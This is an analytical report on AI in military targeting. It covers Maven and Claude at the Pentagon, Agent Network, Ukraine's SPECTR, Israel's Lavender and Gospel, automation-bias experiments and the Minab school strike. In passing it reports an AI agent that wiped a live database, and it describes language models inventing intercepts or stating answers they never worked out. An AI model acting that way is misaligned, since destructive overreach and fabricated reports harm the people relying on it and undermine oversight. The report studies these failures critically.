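Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude. He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. He claimed the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The timing fits the September deadline, but Sankar speaks for the supplier, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a confirmation. Michael had said earlier in the year that fitting a new model into classified systems took a lot of work. The answers could also have changed without interrupting operations. Staff had spent more than a year learning how to phrase questions for Claude, and another model may respond differently to the same wording. A headquarters could measure the difference by giving both models the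 same questions and documents, but only while it still had access to Claude.

### Agents and SPECTR

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, it can start the process without a question from an analyst. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contractors, and the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners.

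According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. But the agents determine which developments a commander sees. If they miss the lorry, the commander may never learn that there was a decision to make. The "seconds" cover only the time taken to turn a finding into options, not the commander's decision or the strike.

The CDAO describes Agent Network's planned scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses. The Pentagon promises testing throughout development and fielding, so the launch did not mean a finished product was in service.

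Supervising the agents may be harder than building them. An intelligence security official who does not work on the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were letting people build their own agents, and that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, said he had seen agents do weeks of analysis in an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent wiped a live database.

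Ukraine is testing a similar assistant called SPECTR. In August, Méheut and Konovalova described it as a chatbot that links to Delta and other software, and said commanders would soon try it when planning attacks. By late September, several combat units were testing it, according to UNN's *It will predict the enemy's actions*. SPECTR's developer, a Defence Ministry centre founded in March with British support, wants it to find patterns, recommend courses of action, predict the enemy's moves and automate routine headquarters work. The centre has not published trial results.

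| System | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude in Maven | Used in the Iran war, since replaced according to Palantir |
| Models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia | In use at the Pentagon according to Palantir |
| Agent Network | Launched in June, with testing planned throughout its development |
| SPECTR | On trial in several Ukrainian combat units |

### A general component and its errors

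When Maven consisted of recognition models, a map and a weapon recommender, its defenders could fairly say that no part of it reasoned about the war in general. In an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman contrasted Maven's beginnings in narrow computer vision with language models, which he described as highly general systems that people can use "to think, research, and reason".

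People disagree about whether the models really reason. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that they cannot reason reliably on hard problems. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Some tasks need more operations than a short answer provides, so the model writes an answer that it cannot have worked out.

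This limit matters for assigning weapons to targets. Twenty weapons can be assigned to 20 targets in about 10²⁶ ways, and a model that outputs one plan as the best in a single sentence has not compared them all. It could instead pass the numbers to a program built for the problem and report the result. Sikka's argument therefore supports giving models such tools and checking that they use them. It does not show that models are useless for easier work, such as finding a report.

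A language model that can handle any subject, even modestly well, is harder to test. Testers can show a launcher detector a thousand images and count its mistakes, because it gives only a few kinds of answer. A language model's possible answers can't be listed, and staff will ask it questions that the testers never thought of.

Language models also introduce new kinds of error. They can describe a radio intercept that never existed, complete with a date and a unit name, whereas a detector might mislabel a crane. At a hypothetical rate of one such invention per thousand pages, six million pages a day would result in 6,000 errors. An analyst can catch an invented intercept by checking the original source, if the software links to it and the analyst has time.

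The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A model asked "What is this lorry?" could answer that it is a crane. If the analyst instead writes "List the evidence that this lorry is a launcher", the model may give only the supporting evidence, and the analyst may then mistake the one-sided list for a balanced assessment.

A summary can also be accurate in every sentence and still hide weak evidence. Suppose that, before any reports arrive, the lorry has a 20 percent chance of being a launcher, and that a report of a launcher is four times as likely if it really is one:

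| Evidence | Chance that the lorry is a launcher |
|---|---|
| No report | 20% |
| One report | 50% |
| Three reports from independent sources | 94% |
| Three reports that all repeat one drone crew's sighting | 50% |

The statement "Three reports describe a launcher" is true in both of the last two cases. Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, as NDTV describes it, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms to corroborate it. The comparison is useful only if the software also traces where each report came from. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

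The Air Force's 2025 planning experiments offer only indirect evidence of how often these errors would occur, because the Air Force has not published how the tools worked. Experimenters could test a language model directly by asking it the same question in ten different wordings and counting how often its ranking of targets changed. They could also plant repeated reports among independent ones, give some analysts the model's summary and others the original reports, and compare how many in each group noticed the repetition.

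If analysts made this check themselves and spent five minutes tracing the reports behind each target, checking 5,000 targets a day would require 52 people working eight-hour shifts, more than twice the staff of the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell.

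## Israel's Lavender and Gospel

An Israeli intelligence officer has described spending about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza before approving it, less than half the 45 seconds that Manson's artillery officer estimated for his own sign-offs. The targets were people whose names came from software called Lavender. A second Israeli tool, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), points analysts to buildings and other physical objects.

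IEMed (2025), a yearbook on Mediterranean affairs, describes Lavender and Gospel as aids for compiling target profiles, which staff then analyse. Gospel suggests buildings and Lavender suggests people, which affects what an analyst can check. An analyst who doubts a suggestion about a building can look at new images of it or have a drone watch the entrance. A man's membership in Hamas's military wing can't be seen from the air, so the analyst has to infer it from sources such as intercepted calls, informants and captured documents.

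### What six officers said

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli news sites. His sources were six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

The officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a militant's supposed characteristics the person shared. The data behind those characteristics included some civil defence workers, Fortune reports, so the software may have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of militancy. Four of the six officers said the software's list at one stage contained as many as 37,000 men, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*. The figure does not show how many of those men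 Israel attacked.

About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct, according to a copy of the investigation on iSideWith. A 10 percent error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 wrong names. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 2,600 and 4,800. The rate would also apply only to the cut-off score used for the sample, because a lower cut-off adds people who match fewer of the characteristics.

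After the approval, officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, according to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024). The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, whom the investigation calls B., used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes him telling Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human". B. also said that reviewers carried out real checks at first but later confirmed only the target's sex, according to Common Dreams.

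Checking only whether a marked person is male catches very few errors. Suppose the system marks 100 people, 10 of them wrongly, and two of those 10 are women. The reviewer removes the two women and approves the other 98, including eight who were wrongly marked. The error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

The officers also said the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas* (2024). A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a man marked as a target came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

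### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says press claims that the tools select targets autonomously, and that Israel uses them for unlawful strikes, are both "completely false" (IDF, 2024). The statement dates from June 2024 and was last updated on 19 October 2026.

It describes Gospel as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. It says Lavender is a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. IDF rules require an analyst to examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target before a commander decides whether to strike. The rules also require an estimate of civilian harm for each strike and forbid striking a whole category of targets without assessing each one.

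Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what the officers said. They said that people approved Lavender's results with hardly any review, not that it attacked anyone by itself, and a rule requiring a thorough review does not prove that one took place. The accounts conflict more over civilian deaths. A standing allowance of 15 to 20 deaths fits the IDF's rules only if it was an upper limit and somebody still assessed each strike. The IDF gives no review times or error rates that would help to decide who is right.

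Sources also disagree on whether anyone checked the names again after the 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan call the use of the tools "a very preliminary" part of targeting, followed by more careful work. An IDF spokesman similarly said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target (GPS Daily, *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*). But the officer who spoke to Abraham said the 20 seconds came before he authorised a bombing, which leaves little room for a long second review.

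Later publications have not resolved the matter. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage, but it offered no figures in that statement. A footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the study of West Point cadets, calls the claim that operators had only seconds "likely incorrect". It cites the Washington Post and attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The footnote is weak evidence against direct testimony, but it offers another explanation, that the commanders' rules mattered more than the reviewers' haste.

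### Three reasons for a shallow review

Giving the officer an hour for each name instead of 20 seconds might help, depending on why the review was shallow.

His own account casts some doubt on whether he simply lacked time, a problem the hour would solve. He said he reviewed dozens of targets a day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes for each, though he may have had other duties. Twenty people spending ten minutes on each name could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 39 eight-hour days. That is slow for an army at war but not impossible, and the army could have assigned more people.

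A reviewer may also lack independent evidence. If the screen shows only a name, a score and a photograph, he can confirm little more than that the target is a man, however long he looks. The officers said that nobody required them to open the raw intelligence, though they may have been able to. Even if they had opened it, they might not have found the error. The IDF says that its tools work with intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed. If an informant named the wrong man, a reviewer who reads the informant's report will probably repeat the software's mistake. To catch it, he needs a source that did not contribute to the score.

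The remaining cause is an order that sets the acceptable error rate and number of civilian deaths in advance. A reviewer with an hour and a full file might conclude that a man is probably a militant but possibly a civil defence worker. If commanders have accepted that one name in ten will be wrong, this doubt is no reason to reject the target. Nor is the presence of a family in the house, if the expected deaths fall within the allowance. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the IDF reportedly considered the 10 percent error rate tolerable, and there was no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

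Of the three problems, only the lack of time is about speed. More reviewers or fewer names per day would fix it, but wouldn't give reviewers another source of information or change an order. The demand for targets may have contributed to all three problems, since a commander who wants more names can get them by waiving checks or accepting more errors. One of Abraham's sources recalled superiors shouting "bring us more targets", according to The Conversation. An army can apply such pressure for more targets even when no individual target is about to escape.

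### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Even a reviewer with enough time, good evidence and strict orders might accept a wrong name because the software proposed it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this tendency on roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

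Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate is not always worse.

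Skill at the task also affected how people responded to AI advice. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after the advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who had identified none. The skilled group followed a well-tested AI more often than one still in testing, while the least skilled followed both about equally.

The description of the adviser influenced people in the experiment, even though a "well-tested" AI was no more likely to be right than an untested one. A confidence score on a targeting screen could influence a reviewer in the same way, whether or not anyone has checked its accuracy, and so could knowing that a list is 90 percent accurate.

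### Cadets, and correct advice that people reject

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
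| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Military training is one possible reason. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, which helps only if descriptions of the testing are accurate.

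*What is Human in Judgment?* treats the 44 and 45 percent as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is right. On these figures, both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it did not reject any advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, there would be about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis uses 516.

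A rough correction can be made by assuming that the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice and that half of the advice was correct. About 59 of the 516 rounds would then have contained a correct recommendation that contradicted the cadet, and the cadets would have rejected around half of those. Aversion on that scale is still a serious problem, because a good system would fail to correct about half of its users' mistakes.

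Both kinds of error have killed people. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to automated identification and partly to crews' practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

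### Time pressure and missing evidence

The aircraft experiments always had a time limit, so they cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested people with and without a time limit in a small medical study, *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

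The AI improved the experts' results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure made these errors larger, because the experts moved closer to the AI's number, but it did not make them more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. If an analyst who did the same estimated a 30 percent chance that a man is a militant, and the software estimated 90 percent, the analyst would move to about 60 percent without any new evidence about the man. Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people under time pressure relied less on automation.

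The strongest overreliance appeared in an experiment with no time limit on the decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had as long as they liked to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

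In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed their answer in 67 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. A robot that spoke and gestured like a person was only slightly more persuasive online than a machine that displayed text.

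The participants could not recheck anything because the mark had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, and they followed wrong advice much less often. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the missing evidence was the cause. But Holbrook and colleagues show that unlimited time gives little protection when the reviewer can check the machine's answer only against memory.

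### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military procedure. The aircraft task comes closer, but it has a visible right answer, unlike the question of whether a man is a militant. Military participants are also rare in this research. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at two US war colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but their stated trust does not show how many wrong names they would catch.

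Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing work that suited their field, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Such workers try to finish as many tasks as possible, so they have little reason to check the advice. A trained analyst would normally have more reason to check it, but one whose superiors demand more targets has much the same incentive as the online workers.

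The experiments may also understate the problem, because the people in all of them gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Reviewers of Lavender's list started with names the software had already marked and had no earlier opinion of their own. The advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved nine correct names in a row may therefore check the tenth less carefully.

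One remedy is to make analysts record their own judgment before the screen shows the score. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that forced people to think reduced overreliance on AI. Explanations are less dependable: *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that they can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, and that designs work best when they lead users to verify the advice independently. An explanation such as "matches 14 characteristics" for a name on Lavender's list would show how the software reached its score, but not whether the man is a militant.

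None of these experiments included a commander who had already accepted some errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges that procedures could tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, and suggests studying this with teams in a lab. Researchers could tell half the teams that their commander accepts one wrong name in ten, give every team the same files and time, and compare how many wrong names each half approves.

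## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. A US intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst could have caught this mistake by looking closely at a satellite image, unlike a mistake about whether a man belongs to Hamas, which nobody can see from the air.

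The Pentagon has said little about the cause. Most of what is publicly known comes from officials involved in its internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran the Bloomberg article, under the title *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Evidence from outside the US government includes satellite images, videos, lists of the dead and a United Nations report.

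### The morning of 28 February

Accounts of the time of the strike differ by about half an hour. The provincial governor put it at around 10:45, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026) records the account of a teacher injured in the schoolyard, who remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. It also cites an Iranian official who spoke of three attacks.

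When the strike hit, the school was already closing and teachers were telephoning parents to collect their children. Many parents say the strike came half an hour or less after the first notice. Anyone watching the building would probably have seen families arriving, but the published accounts do not mention a drone or an analyst watching it.

Boys had the school's ground floor and girls the floor above, according to an Iranian news agency cited by Airwars. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) notes that the children were just starting their school week. These details answer early doubts about the attack from Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), who asked what boys would be doing in a girls' school on a Saturday morning.

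Other claims blamed Iran. Social media users shared a photograph of a failed Iranian missile that they said had hit the school. New Lines Magazine reports that the photograph came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible in Minab. On 9 March President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but US officials offered no evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The images examined for that article show at least one Tomahawk hitting nearby buildings, and traces of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

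Al Jazeera (2026) concluded from videos and satellite images that the attackers had probably targeted the school deliberately. The precision of the missiles suggests that somebody aimed at the building, but it does not show that anyone involved knew it was a school. The officials who described the internal investigation attribute the strike to a series of mistakes.

### The number of dead

The two most detailed counts are almost the same. In April the prosecutor of Minab county reduced the official Iranian toll from 168 to 156. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars compiled its own list from dozens of sources, and by October it had identified at least 157 people by name.

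Higher figures from the first weeks continued to circulate. In November, President Masoud Pezeshkian still spoke of 168 murdered children, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*. That number was the earlier Iranian toll for everyone killed, including adults.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador, in The Independent | March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
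| Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars | April | 156 | 120 students |
| Klare | May | Over 170 | Most of the dead |
| Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 | 123, all aged 13 or younger |
| President Pezeshkian, in Al-Ahed News | November | 168 | All 168, by his account |

A toll of about 157 is the best supported, because both detailed counts rest on identified individuals.

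### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon had apparently not published its investigation by early December 2026. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that Central Command, which carried out the strike, had appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News.

Officials have given no cause since then. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, according to Airwars. Trump told reporters that month that "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

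Officials close to the investigation contradict him. They told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 20 October, Hegseth told a reporter that the investigation was ongoing and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (exchange posted by Rupar, 2026). On 22 November, after the elections, a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic still described the causes as undisclosed.

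A second review, the US armed forces' damage assessment, which can have up to three phases, may never have been finished. According to a CNN report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), the first two phases took less than a week and confirmed US responsibility, but the Pentagon never authorised the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the available information. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, based on the same CNN report, calls the review delayed and mentions the separate investigation begun in March, in which service members gave interviews. The damage assessment could therefore be unfinished even if the general's investigation is nearly complete.

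Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress have demanded the findings since at least July. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release. The House wording is weak because the 30 days don't begin while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing.

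### From a compound to a target

According to the officials, the strike resulted from many small decisions, and staff had several chances to prevent it. The earliest came almost a decade before the war. The school stands on land that once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

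Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, which summarises an essay on the strike, reports that an entry in a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the building as military. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. A targeteer who later opened the main record would have seen the old classification but not the analyst's remarks.

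Commanders may also have had a general warning. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), says CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If the Minab record carried such a warning, someone had reason to order a new image and decided to proceed without one.

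In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said this plan left less time to finalise the target list. The IRGC's naval division was high on Central Command's list because it can disrupt shipping in the Persian Gulf. Staff entered the Minab site in Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

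Maven saved time at this stage. In past conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how they served the aims of an operation. Much of that work now took several minutes, not including the later reviews or the missile's flight. How long any reviewer spent on the Minab site is not public. The strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds (1,000 targets in 24 hours), but staff had largely done the reviews beforehand, so this figure does not show how long the reviews took.

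The site then passed through the remaining steps of the kill chain, and none of the people who reviewed it there removed it. Several reviews give less protection than their number suggests, because each reviewer has a different job. A lawyer can correctly advise that an IRGC base is a lawful target, and a targeteer can correctly choose a missile for a two-storey building, without either of them checking whether the building still belongs to the IRGC.

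### Ten people reduced to one

Specialists in civilian harm might have asked that question. The Biden administration expanded the teams of these specialists after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a site, assessing who is likely to be there and working out less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

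*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Hegseth cut the programme although all the top commanders he had polled in 2025 advised keeping it intact. *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) reports that lawmakers warned the cuts might break the law. By August the Pentagon was considering partly restoring the programme.

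Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials cited the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, though they were not mandatory.

Staffing alone would have made a full check impossible. If checking a recent image and public sources took 30 minutes per site, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Ten people would need 50 hours each, or about a week, and one person working 40 hours a week would need more than 12 weeks. Checking only the 200 oldest records would take 100 hours, which is 10 hours each for ten people or two and a half weeks for one person.

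It is unclear whether the team would have found the mistake. A specialist who assessed the compound's surroundings but accepted the building's classification could have missed it too. Still, the school operated openly, so a search for civilian sites in Minab would have had a good chance of finding it.

### The dispute over Maven

The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected the platform to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

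Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract.

Both sides could be right, because software can work exactly as the contract specifies while its users count on a check that it doesn't perform. The aircraft experiments on automation bias tested whether people accept a wrong recommendation. At Minab, some staff may also have felt reassured because the software gave no warning, but the lack of a warning is informative only if the software checks for the problem.

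It is harder to say whether Palantir should have prevented this misunderstanding. The company did not create the old record, and a supplier cannot be expected to know what every building in Iran is used for. But several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. Their job is to keep the software running, so people who knew its limits were close to its users. Users could also reasonably but wrongly assume that a platform combining so many sources compares them.

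The command's responsibility is easier to establish. Commanders choose which checks a target must pass, and they could easily have told staff that Maven did not verify the age of the intelligence. The essay summarised by Briefly disputes that AI was to blame. The officials' account supports the essay about the origin of the error, but not its claim that AI had no part in what followed.

### Without the software

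Asking whether each failure could have happened without AI separates the software's contribution from the rest:

| Failure | Possible without AI? | Effect of speed or misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the main record after the school was walled off | Yes | None known |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected system | Yes | None known |
| Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Yes | Time pressure is a likely reason |
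| Staff prepared the target list in minutes | Not at this pace | Less time in which someone might notice the error |
| Reviewers kept the wrong label | Yes | Haste, and possibly trust in Maven |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Yes | The pace made the missing staff matter more |
| Staff relied on Maven to flag old information | No | Misplaced trust |

The first two failures would have been enough to put a school on a target list in any decade. The Minab site appeared to be an IRGC naval facility, which put it in one of the most important groups of targets. An army that used paper lists in February 2026 might well have chosen it too, even if it could have prepared only 300 targets for the first day.

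The argument for partly blaming the software is that it made a list of that size practical. Without it, hours of manual preparation would have forced Central Command to use more people, start earlier or strike fewer targets. With more people or more time, somebody might have opened the 2018 image. But much of the time Maven saved may have been time that people would have spent copying entries rather than examining them.

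There was also less reason to hurry than with the lorry, because the building in Minab was a deliberate target that had stood in the same place for years. Officials wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and delaying the whole campaign could have lost them the advantage of surprise. Leaving one unverified building off the first day's list would probably have done the campaign very little harm.

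On the officials' account, therefore, the strike would not have happened without the outdated record. The compressed schedule and the trust in Maven made it less likely that anyone would correct the record in time. The Pentagon could estimate how much less likely by counting how many of the 1,000 targets had old classifications and how many sites reviewers removed before the strikes. If they removed 50 for outdated intelligence, the review worked reasonably well but missed a terrible case, whereas it was probably a formality if they removed none.

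### The United Nations finding

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the Minab strike and one in Lamerd the same day, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the Minab target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

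The accusation of an indiscriminate attack differs from Al Jazeera's. The mission's criticism of the verification would apply even if everyone involved believed the building was a base. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires, and the 18-page report is not binding, but it could serve as evidence in later cases. Iran says it has started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries over the strike.

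The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Asked about the strike more generally, a senior administration official said "the United States does not target civilians". Hegseth had said much the same in March. These statements address the accusation of a deliberate attack on children, but not that of inadequate checking.

Orenstein's legal analysis of the strike asks how the law protects civilians when the intelligence behind an attack is wrong. The answer depends largely on which checks were feasible, since that is the standard Article 57 sets. A commander can argue that he relied in good faith on the official database and had more than 1,000 targets to approve. But the satellite images were commercially available, the website was public, and the United States chose the date of the attack and the number of targets. If a self-imposed deadline counted as a limit on what was feasible, an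 attacker could reduce its legal duty by planning more strikes.

### Re-checking the targets

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Without more detail, this is weak evidence that the functions work. The anomalies could be as serious as a hospital listed as a barracks or as minor as a misspelt place name, and the number of errors the functions missed is unknown.

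The new functions can only find problems in material they can read. If they reread only the main database entry for the Minab site, it would probably still look like a consistent record of an IRGC facility. They would need the 2019 note, recent images or public sources such as the school's website. A much simpler rule that flags every building nobody has verified within a set period would also have helped. This requires no AI, but the record must contain the date when someone last examined the site. The date of the last edit is not enough, because correcting a spelling mistake would make old intelligence look new.

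A first test could give the software the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, but passing would prove little on its own because the developers built the functions with that case in mind. For a better test, testers outside Palantir would choose a mix of other sites, some correctly classified and some that have changed their purpose.

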